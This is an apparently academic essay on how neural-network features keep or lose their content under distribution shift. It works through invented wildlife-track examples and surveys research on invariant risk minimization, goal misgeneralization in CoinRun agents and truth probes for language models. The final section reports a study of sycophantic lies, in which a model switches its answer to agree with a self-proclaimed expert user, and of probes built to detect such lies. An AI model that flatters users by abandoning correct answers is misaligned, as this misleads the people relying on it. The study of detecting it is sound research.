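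They tested the idea with coloured digits. They labelled each MNIST image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it showed one from 5 to 9, and then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The shape of a digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time. Next they coloured each image red or green to match its label, with exceptions at a different rate in each environment. If the two labels are equally common, the probabilities are as follows.

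| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(label 1, given a digit from 5 to 9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(label 1, given red) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Shape, unlike colour, satisfies the condition. But colour predicts the label better in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, so networks trained in the ordinary way rely mainly on it. They got 87.4% right in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows if just scaling the network's output up or down could reduce the error in some environment, which is a sign that the same output means different things in different environments. Networks trained this way scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% in the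 test, close to the best possible 75%.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Millikan would separate accidental correlations of this kind from those that hold for a reason within a limited domain. The colours matched the labels because a program assigned them that way, and cows stand on grass because farmers put them there. Neither correlation is accidental, but their domains do not extend to the test environment.

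### Is invariance the same as having a reason?

Invariance and Millikan's requirement do agree about mixtures, such as the gulls that came inland either to shelter or to follow fishing boats. Someone who compared a coast with many boats to a coast with few would find that the gulls fail the invariance condition, and would have grounds to suspect a second reason for their coming inland. A researcher with a large dataset can make this kind of comparison without knowing what sustains the correlations in it. That is an advantage over Millikan's requirement, which comes with no procedure for checking it.

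But a reason can persist while the probability of the label given the feature changes. The claw unit was active on 94% of fox prints and 4% of lynx prints. With equal numbers of each animal, the probability of a fox given an active unit is 0.96. In a forest where foxes make only 10% of the prints, it is

0.1 × 0.94 / (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.72.

The animals' feet are the same in both forests, and so is the way they mark the snow. Only the number of foxes differs, yet the unit fails the condition. Arjovsky and colleagues' first example has the same structure. In it, a cause X₁ and some noise, each with variance σ², produce Y, and Y plus a fixed amount of noise produces X₂. The best linear estimate of Y from X₁ is always X₁ itself. The best estimate from X₂ is

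σ² / (σ² + ½) × X₂,

which gives 0.95 X₂ when σ² is 10 and 0.98 X₂ when it is 20. Nothing has happened to the rule by which Y produces X₂. The condition rejects X₂ all the same, because X₂ is an effect of what we want to predict.

This matters for Millikan because most of her signs are effects. A print is an effect of a bird, and its strength as a sign of that bird always depends partly on how common the bird is. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the direction of causation in a dialogue between two students. One reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the distribution of labels given the input tends to be stable when the input causes the label and to vary when the label causes the input. The other replies that in most image classification a person wrote the label after looking at the picture, so the picture causes the label. Both may be right about our network, because the ranger's word "fox"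 is an effect of the print, and the print is an effect of the fox. Invariance is a reasonable test if the network's job is to predict what a ranger would write, but if its job is to find foxes, the test will reject good signs when foxes are more common in some places than in others.

The invariance condition is also too demanding for an animal that never travels. Quail prints fail it because they don't indicate quail in both woods, yet a fox that never leaves the quail wood relies on them to find food. Invariance picks out correlations whose domains cover every environment being compared. A network that will be used anywhere should rely on those correlations, but local natural information doesn't have to hold in every environment.

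The method meant to find invariant features has separate problems. *Fishr* (2021) notes that the settings behind the result on coloured digits came from a random search over 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of colour and digit, making colour the stable guide and digit the unstable one. In the abstract this is the same problem, but the practical method failed most clearly in this version, which suggests that its original success depended partly on how networks process colour and shape. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on its own coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. The method never did better than ordinary training, though a network that saw the digits in grey did well. These failures to find an invariant feature leave open whether finding one would be enough.

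Testing whether a correlation holds across several training environments would not be enough, because the environments may all lack the same cases. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset are useless for this test, since they follow the same distribution. They prove that what is invariant in training is invariant everywhere, but their proof covers only linear models and requires enough environments that differ in the right ways. They could not prove the same for networks in general. Suppose the wildlife service adds a forest fifty miles away, with the same proportions of foxes and lynxes, and finds that the claw unit is right equally often in both. The unit passes the test. But neither forest has any dogs, which also leave clawed prints, so no number of photographs from the two forests would show that the unit will fail near a village. The service would do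 better to ask the rangers what other animals leave clawed prints and where those animals live.

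## What happens to a feature's content when the distribution shifts?

A conservation trust wants to feed the quail in the quail wood through the winter. Its volunteers watch from a hide to see which animal makes each track, then photograph the track and label it "quail" or "not quail". Half of the photographs show quail tracks. The trust trains a network on them, and one feature close to the output comes to fire (become highly active) on 95% of the quail tracks and 5% of the others. When the feature fires, the network usually answers "quail", and the trust puts out grain beside the track. The trust has kept the network for several winters because quail came and ate the grain.

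Then the trust moves its cameras to the pheasant wood, where pheasants leave tracks of exactly the same shape as quail tracks. The feature fires on nearly all of these tracks, so the trust puts out grain for quail that aren't there.

### Four verdicts on one feature

There are at least four things one could say about a firing that a pheasant's track causes.

1. The feature still represents a quail, so it misrepresents what made this track.
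2. The feature still represents a quail, but this firing carries no information that a quail passed.
3. The firing carries information about a pheasant, and the feature's content will change only if someone trains the network further or puts it to a different use.
4. The feature only ever represented a track of a certain shape, so there is no error.

Someone who accepts Millikan's theory can accept the first three together. The content is *quail* because quail explain why acting on the feature used to work, and moving a camera doesn't change that history. So the firing is false, and it carries no natural information that a quail passed, because natural information can't be false. A firing can also be true without carrying that information, like a bee's dance that is right by luck.

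Millikan proposed in 2012 that natural information is an affordance. If so, whether the firing carries information about a pheasant depends on who could use that information. A gamekeeper who knows where the camera stands can take the firing as a sign of a pheasant. The trust's software responds to every firing in the same way, so the firing gives it no information about a pheasant.

Dretske's theory also allows the feature to keep its content, because it fixes content during a learning period. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, points out that on the strict version of that theory, a representation can be false only outside the environment where the creature acquired it. The feature could then misrepresent in the pheasant wood but not in the quail wood. On Millikan's account, the 5% of its firings that were wrong in the quail wood were already misrepresentations, so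 a shift can make errors more common but isn't needed for them to occur.

On a theory based only on correlations, none of these firings counts as an error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives the example of a neural state that fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for an impersonator. If content depends only on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, the state seems to mean *Halle Berry or an impersonator*. Our feature would likewise mean *quail or pheasant*.

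A pheasant's track really does have the shape the feature responds to, so the feature is correct about the track if it represents only that shape, but wrong if it represents a quail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the same issue by asking what makes a network's representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things. Buckner calls contents like *cat-shaped thing* modest and contents like *cat* ambitious. Modest contents stay close to what a system can tell apart, and he finds them most plausible for simple components, such as edge-detecting cells in early vision. A theory that derives content from what a state responds to, such as Karen Neander's, tends to favour the shape.

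A consumer-based theory favours *quail* here, much as it favoured *fox* over *claw marks*. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of dragonfly neurons that fire when a small target crosses the dragonfly's field of view and send it after a mosquito. Once the neurons have fired, the dragonfly can catch a meal only if there is a mosquito, and the pattern of light on its retina contributes nothing further.

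Artiga argues that this still leaves too many candidates, since the mosquito's nutritional value and small size also help explain the dragonfly's success. For our feature, the candidates include *quail* and *seed-eating bird*, and the choice matters because pheasants eat grain. If the trust had wanted only to feed birds, *seed-eating bird* would explain its successes at least as well as *quail*, and the firings in the pheasant wood would be true. But this trust counts quail and treats grain eaten by other birds as wasted, so *quail* is the better answer. Whether the feature is in error among the pheasants therefore depends on what its users counted as success in the quail wood.

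Buckner's own theory gives a different result, because it holds that a representation's content is whatever property error-correction would probably lead the system to track better in its environment. On this view, a frog that goes on snapping at pellets forever never had the content *fly*. A network with fixed weights is like the frog in that it never corrects its errors. But if its training continues in the pheasant wood, that wood becomes the relevant environment, so the feature's content could change on arrival, before any weight does. Buckner intends the theory for whole agents that check predictions against what they observe next, so it may not apply to one feature of a classifier that learns from volunteers' labels.

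### New inputs, same relation to the labels

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives formulas for the usual types, where P is the old distribution and Q the new one:

- covariate shift, in which the inputs change: P(x)P(y | x) → Q(x)P(y | x)
- label shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change: P(x | y)P(y) → P(x | y)Q(y)
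- concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes: P(x)P(y | x) → P(x)Q(y | x)

These definitions refer only to probabilities, so they leave open whether the reason for a correlation persists. They don't even specify every probability. For instance, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the usual definition of label shift doesn't specify whether P(x) changes.

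The quail wood gives an example of covariate shift if a ruler lies beside every track. During training, the cameras stood one metre above the mud, so a quail's 4-centimetre track was 400 pixels long in the photographs, and the feature came to respond to tracks of about that length. Volunteers later raise the cameras to two metres, so a quail's track is now 200 pixels long and a crow's 8-centimetre track is 400. The relation between photographs and labels is the same, since anyone can still identify the bird by comparing the track with the ruler. But the feature now fires for crows and not for quail.

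A chain of two correlations connects the feature to quail. Quail still leave 4-centimetre tracks, because their feet haven't changed. But the feature's firings correlated with 4-centimetre tracks only because the cameras were one metre up, and that correlation ended when the volunteers raised them. So the feature has left its domain, even though P(y | x) hasn't changed.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a model generalizes beyond its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the mechanism that generated the data. An approximation may be accurate on the training distribution and fail elsewhere. Here the approximation is "400 pixels", and the exact rule is

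length of track = length of ruler × (pixels in track / pixels in ruler).

A feature that followed this rule would work at any camera height, but it would still fire on pheasants' tracks in the pheasant wood, because measuring a track correctly doesn't establish which bird made it. Not every user needs an exact rule, either. The trust could have relied on the 400-pixel rule for years if nobody had moved the cameras.

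In this case, anyone who thinks the feature represented only a track of a certain shape and size must count its response to the crow's larger track as an error, which they hoped to avoid. They could say instead that the feature represented a pattern 400 pixels long, but then it could be wrong only when it failed to respond in its usual way, and the content would add nothing to a description of what makes the feature fire.

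### New frequencies of the labels

Suppose that the cameras stay at one metre in the quail wood, but a hard winter kills most of the quail. The feature still fires on 95% of quail tracks and 5% of the others. If π is the share of photographs that show quail tracks, then by Bayes' theorem

P(quail | firing) = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)).

When 50% of the photographs show quail tracks, 95% of the feature's firings are right (0.475 / 0.5). When only 1% do, 10,000 photographs include 100 of quail tracks. The feature fires on 95 of those and on 495 of the other 9,900, so only 95 of its 590 firings are right, about 16%.

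| Photographs that show quail tracks | Firings that are right | Photographs on which the feature is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 95% |

The last column counts both firings on quail tracks and silences on other tracks. It stays at 95% because the feature makes the same share of mistakes on each kind of track, so the trust wouldn't notice the problem if it monitored only overall accuracy.

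The claw unit also became less reliable where foxes were scarce. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that, in general, P(x | y) can stay the same while P(y | x) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives diseases and their symptoms as a typical case in which the label causes the input.

On Millikan's 2017 account, which sets no minimum strength for the correlation, the feature is still in its domain, because the reasons that tracks go with quail in this wood all still hold. A firing that a quail's track causes still carries the information that a quail passed, and any firing still multiplies the odds of a quail by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. A firing raises those odds from 1:1 to 19:1 at 50% prevalence, and from 1:99 to 19:99 at 1%. The correlation is weaker because the odds start lower, while the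 feature responds to each track as it did before.

Her 2004 account is less clear, because there she required the correlation to be strong enough to have influenced how the sign was used. Suppose that each pile of grain costs the trust £1 and that it values feeding a quail at £4, so that acting on a firing is worthwhile only if the probability of a quail is above 25%. The trust would never have adopted the network for a feature that was right 16% of the time, so one could argue that the domain has ended. But if the trust valued feeding a quail at £10, a 16% chance would be good enough and the domain would not have ended. It is odd for the boundary to depend on how much the trust values quail, which has nothing to do with why tracks and quail go together. It is better to say that the sign is still in its domain but has become too weak for the trust to use. The domain ends when the last quail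 dies, long after the feature has become useless to the trust.

Most firings are now false, but the feature's content hasn't changed, because false alarms don't alter what made its earlier use succeed. The trust can also correct for the scarcity of quail with a method described in *Shift Happens* (2021) that uses Bayes' theorem to adjust a classifier's probabilities to new label frequencies. The trust needs only the new value of π, since the figures of 95% and 5% still hold.

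The trust may not know that it needs this correction, however. At 1% prevalence the feature fires on 5.9% of photographs, down from half. A volunteer who saw only that drop couldn't tell whether the quail had died or someone had raised the cameras, so the trust would have to send someone to look at the mud. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that it can be impossible to know in advance whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred, though the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates.

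### A changed relation between inputs and labels

Return to the pheasant wood. Suppose that quail make 1% of the tracks photographed there, pheasants make 40%, and other animals make the rest. The feature fires on 95% of the pheasants' tracks, as it does on the quail's, and on 5% of the others. Then

P(quail | firing) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.38 + 0.0295) ≈ 0.023.

Quail are as rare as they were after the hard winter, but only about 2% of firings are now right, instead of 16%. A firing multiplies the odds of a quail by about 2.3, down from 19. If the trust corrected only for the scarcity of quail, its estimate would be seven times too high. *Shift Happens* notes that this kind of shift is generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

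Many other birds in the pheasant wood have such feet, so one of the reasons for the original correlation no longer holds there. The feature is therefore outside the domain in which it was a strong sign of quail. The few quail in the wood may still support a separate, weak correlation, but that correlation is not why the trust adopted the network.

But the move between woods counts as a change in the relation between inputs and labels only because the trust used two labels. If the volunteers had labelled tracks "quail", "pheasant" or "other", each label would go with the same kinds of track in both woods and only the label frequencies would differ, so the move would be a label shift. A label shift can leave the domain intact, as when quail become scarce, or end it, as when look-alikes become common. To tell which has happened, we have to know which frequency changed and whether the sign's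 reliability depended on it.

People can also change the relation by changing what they count as success. Suppose the trust decides to feed partridges as well as quail and to label the tracks of both "quail". The birds leave the same tracks as before, and the feature is as good a sign of quail as ever. If it doesn't fire on a partridge's track, that is an error by the trust's new standard, but that standard played no part in the history that gave the feature its content.

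### Further training

No weights have changed in any of these cases. Suppose the trust now trains the network further on photographs of pheasants' tracks, labelled "not quail". As with the claw unit, each photograph changes the weight v from the feature to the output by η(y − p)a, where y is 0 and p is the probability of "quail". If η is 0.1, the activation a is 2, v starts at 1.5, and nothing else feeds the output, then p starts at 0.95.

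The first photograph lowers v by 0.19. After nine, v is about 0.06, and what remains comes from the quail wood, since every photograph from the pheasant wood has reduced it. So the new training has weakened the use that gave the feature the content *quail*, but hasn't given the feature a new use. The tenth photograph takes v just below 0. Once v is negative, firing makes the answer "quail" less probable, and the successes in the quail wood no longer explain how the network uses the feature. If further training removes the old content at some point, this is a good candidate for when it happens.

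A gamekeeper who wants to find pheasants might instead rename the output "pheasant" and label pheasant tracks 1. The network already gives these tracks a probability of 0.95, so the first photograph raises v by less than 0.01. After a hundred photographs, v is about 2.0, and roughly a quarter of that is due to pheasants. The feature fires on the same tracks as before, but its firings now lead the keeper to pheasants. It is hard to believe that they still mean *quail*, which would make nearly all of them false.

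Biologists face a similar question about feathers, which may first have spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) discusses several ways to decide which effect is a trait's function. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths require *recent* natural selection for that effect. This rule usefully denies a function to vestigial traits, such as the eyes of naked mole rats, which once allowed sight but no longer do. Schwartz objects that selection needs inherited variation, and there may have been none recently, even in a very useful trait. Selection may also have removed the variants for some other reason. For example, when researchers studying a gene's role in the immune system bred mice without it, most of the mice died during development or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not formed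 properly.

Schwartz's own account requires that selection favoured the trait at some time for having a certain effect, and that this effect recently contributed to survival and reproduction. If we replace survival and reproduction with success in use, the feature meets only one condition for each bird after the keeper has used the network for a while without retraining it. Training shaped the feature to find quail, but finding quail no longer contributes to success. Finding pheasants does contribute, but nothing has shaped or retained the feature for that. So on this application of Schwartz's account, the feature has neither function. It meets both conditions for pheasants once training on the keeper's own photographs has modified the connection, or once he has kept this network instead of a rival because it finds pheasants.

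Godfrey-Smith's rule causes the difficulty that Schwartz describes, because a feature that already works well for the keeper produces little error and therefore little new training. Griffiths avoids part of the difficulty by defining "recent" as a period long enough for a useless trait to degenerate at the expected rate of mutation. Networks have no random mutation during training, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls the crucial disanalogy with natural selection. But developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the factor is 0.9999 per step, a weight that training never reinforces halves in about 6,900 steps, and only an eighth of what the quail contributed to v remains after 21,000. If v is still large by then, the pheasants' tracks must have kept restoring it, much as selection maintains a useful trait against mutation.

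Weight decay therefore lets us measure how far new training has replaced the old. It doesn't give an exact moment of replacement, and for some time both the old and the new training will help explain the connection's strength. During that time, the content may be indeterminate between *quail* and *pheasant*.

It is unclear how recent Millikan thinks selection must be. Schwartz reads her as setting no limit on how long ago it occurred, while Artiga lists her among those who define function by selection in the recent past. Without a limit, the quail that shaped the connection would always remain a candidate for its content, however long the keeper trained the network on pheasants. So anyone who applies her view to networks that undergo further training probably needs a limit.

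The keeper might not have to wait for any of this. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses the objection that Millikan's theory can't give new functions to traits that an individual acquires during its life. Justin Garson has raised this objection, but he concedes that her notions of adapted and derived functions might account for such functions. The keeper's purpose could then give the network's answers the derived function of indicating pheasants from the day he renames the output. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, describe a less historical alternative, on which a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's goals. If we extend this to tools, the feature would acquire a new function when it regularly helped the keeper, regardless of what had shaped it. But it would also lose its old function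 in the pheasant wood if it regularly failed to help the trust there, and then it would be hard to say why its firings were errors.

Shea's theory is also historical, but both the creation and the reinforcement of a disposition can matter. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows him in counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. By this standard, the quail created the network's disposition to respond to such tracks, and the pheasants now reinforce it. The standard provides no way to weigh the two when they conflict.

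Researchers can compare a network's features before and after further training with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a common set of features from the activations of both versions. It can potentially identify which features the versions share and which belong to only one (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used a crosscoder to compare language models in this way, on about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) from outside the new training data. The results suggested that further training progressively suppresses or removes some of the original features.

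A feature that has disappeared no longer represents anything, but one that remains may have different content. The keeper's feature fires on the same tracks in both versions of his network, so a crosscoder would probably count it as shared. To tell whether its content has changed, we would also need to know how the later layers and the keeper use it.

### Is the choice only one of description?

If the weights are fixed, a sceptic would be right that the four verdicts are just different ways to describe the same events. On all four, the same photographs make the feature fire and the same answers follow, so no test of the network's outputs will show whether the feature represented a quail or a shape.

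The claim about information predicts that changes outside the network can affect the feature's usefulness. If that usefulness depends on an absence of pheasants, the feature should fail wherever pheasants move in, even if nobody touches the cameras, and recover if the pheasants leave. But one could accept this prediction whether the feature's content was *quail* or *track shape*.

We can choose between those contents by examining the cases in the quail wood where one was true and the other false, as *claw marks* was true of the clawed lynx prints and *fox* was false. Suppose the feature sometimes fired there on tracks that stray pheasants had left. If the shape explained the network's success, putting out grain should have worked in those cases too. We could check the trust's records to see whether quail came. The records can show what content the feature has if content depends on what explains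 success, but they can't establish that philosophical claim.

The two contents also help to explain different things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that judges whether two shapes are the same and sometimes gives the wrong label. The paper argues that it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents the shapes as the same, and perhaps that this helps to explain the wrong label. Someone who thinks our feature's content is *track shape* can explain the answer "quail" without mentioning any error, since the shape made the feature fire and the firing produced the answer. But on that view the feature is right in both woods, so its accuracy can't explain why quail ate the grain in one and not in the other. If the content is *quail*, the firings were mostly true where quail ate the grain and mostly false where they didn't. However,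 the feature fires at pheasants' tracks because of their shape, which the content *quail* doesn't explain.

The sceptic could reply that we should use both explanations and stop arguing about which one gives the content. For this network, that would lose little. The choice would matter more if the trust wanted to repair a network that also used the feature to estimate a bird's size or direction of travel. As with the claw unit in the larger network, the feature's uses would have the track's shape in common, so *track shape* would be the better account of its content. The feature would then be right in the pheasant wood, and the mistake would lie in its connection to the answer "quail". Retraining the feature itself might damage the other estimates. The trust could check which answers depend on the feature by switching it off and seeing which ones got worse.

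## What do experiments show when networks leave their training data?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how agents, which are programs that choose actions, perform on levels they did not play in training. The program that generates the levels always puts the coin at the far right, so in these levels the right-hand end is a perfect sign of the coin. The correlation holds because of how that program places the coin, so the sign's domain ends when someone changes the program.

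### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues made that change in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained neural-network agents on 100,000 ordinary levels by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned it reward.

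An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Rohin Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. So the coin seems to have had very little effect on where the agents went. It may have had some effect, because Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that.

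When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, the agents became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect it anywhere. The strength of the correlation between the coin and the far right can't explain the first result, because the coin was still there in at least 98% of the levels. A theory based on past successes explains it better. In the levels with a randomly placed coin, the agent earned its reward by reaching the coin and not the end of the level, so training included successes that only the coin explains.

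A few exceptions are not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It still used the corner as a guide when training placed the cheese anywhere in a region around it, unless that region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar game with cheese and a dish, where only the cheese earned reward. Agents were more likely to go for the dish when six channels of their input showed its position than when one did. What a network learns to follow therefore depends on how easily it can detect each candidate, as well as on which candidate explains the reward.

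### What the CoinRun agents represent

Langosco and colleagues' agents have an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but did not differ discernibly between images with and without a coin. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued to the right in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall.

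On Millikan's approach, the critic's estimate has the function of predicting reward, because training adjusted the critic according to the reward that followed. A high estimate beside a wall with no coin is therefore false, as a firing for quail is false when a pheasant made the track. It also carries no natural information that reward is coming. If a feature inside the critic responds to the wall, and the critic has no other use for it, *coin nearby* is a better candidate for its content than *wall*, which would make the feature false here too. The wall itself brought no reward in training, and the critic's use of the feature succeeded because a coin was next to the wall.

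The actor is a different case because all four verdicts on the quail feature depend on there being a feature. An agent that always runs right and jumps when something is in the way doesn't need to represent the coin at all.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) infer that a CoinRun agent's activations do not capture the coin. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. When this program received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. When it received the agent's activations instead, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, usually near ledges. This evidence is indirect, because the program might have had access to the coin's position but found ledges a good enough guide.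 Langosco and colleagues' maps of the pixels that influenced the critic also occasionally highlighted the coin. Training a classifier to find the coin's position from each layer's activations would be a more direct test.

Training history also affects what an agent does in unfamiliar mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs. So the agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between such pairs.

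Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage didn't reward. When the two objects had a colour or shape in common, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The gamekeeper's feature is similar, because both quail and pheasants contributed to its connection to the output. These results don't show that content depends on history, because the history affects the agent only through the weights it leaves behind. Someone who thinks that content depends on present dispositions would expect the same results.

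### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Many probes are for large language models, which are trained to predict the next token of a text. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to use a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the probes also worked on subjects absent from their training data. If a language model represents what is true, such a probe might detect when the model's output is false.

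Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained similar probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers they tried.

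| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, after training on affirmative statements about other subjects | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, after training that added the affirmative versions and negations about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature, one that goes with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. Later work has made it clearer what that feature could be. *Truth is Universal* (2024) separates a general truth direction in the activations from a second direction that also depends on whether the statement is negated. Here is a simplified version. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activations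 vary with τ along the first direction and with τp along the second. A probe that gives these directions the weights g and q will score a statement

gτ + qτp.

The probe's output is (g + q)τ for affirmative statements, so any positive weights do equally well in training. For negated statements it is (g − q)τ. If q is larger than g, the probe classifies every true negation as false and every false one as true, which would explain why so many of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements must rely on the first direction, and *Truth is Universal* reports that such probes also work on other topics.

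The best truth direction depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts, and from layer 4 onwards they were nearly perfect on such facts. On negations, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones, but probes in the middle layers worked well on them.

τp has the same value for "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", because the second is both false and negated. A direction in the early layers that varies with τp therefore indicates whether the earth orbits the sun, regardless of which sentence the model is processing. If later layers combine this with the word "not" to compute whether the sentence is true, then *the earth orbits the sun* is a better candidate for the feature's content than *this sentence is true*. The feature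 would then be accurate for both sentences, and would seem wrong about negations only because researchers mistook it for an indicator of whether the sentence is true.

A probe may also pick up wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a second classifier on short word sequences from the same statements, without access to the language model. It re-examines Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 result that truth probes transfer between datasets. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish words and their English translations, where chance is 0.5. The wording classifier scored 0.49, so wording can't explain the probes' success. But after training only on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than", the wording classifier scored 0.00. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model did hardly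 better, at 0.07, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

### Has the feature changed, or has the probe failed?

If a probe fails on new statements, the model's activations may no longer differ between true and false statements, or they may differ in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, test which is the case by training a new probe on the altered statements. If the new probe works, the information is still in the activations and the old probe missed it. If it also fails, the information has at least become harder to extract.

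Haller and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French or Spanish. On the original simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. With more typos or odder word order, even newly trained probes did worse. The drop was about the same when Haller and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer in its usual test. So these changes seem to affect the activations themselves, although people can easily read many of the altered sentences.

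Negation was an exception. A new probe did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the probes. The network does seem to keep the information about truth, but it doesn't follow that a single feature represents truth in both kinds of statement. Within a set of negated statements, a probe can separate true from false perfectly by reversing the sign of the second direction. The probes from the middle layers are better evidence for a single feature, because they worked on negations without new training.

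Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same pattern with lies. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of statement, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so there is a direction that works for sycophantic lies.

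These may not all be lies. To collect them, Ying and colleagues asked the model a question in science or mathematics, then asked again after a made-up user had claimed expertise and given an answer. They counted the second reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. But a person who changed her mind after hearing from someone with a PhD in mathematics might be sincere. If the model's features represent the user's answer as true after the switch, a probe that reports this is correct, and the researchers' label is wrong.

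The difference between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods also grew when developers trained the models further to act as assistants. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of statement had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the assistant version. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for each version, so the drop isn't simply an old probe failing on a new model. The further training seems to have rearranged the features, but it may not have changed their content, because a direction can move while later layers still use it for the same purpose.

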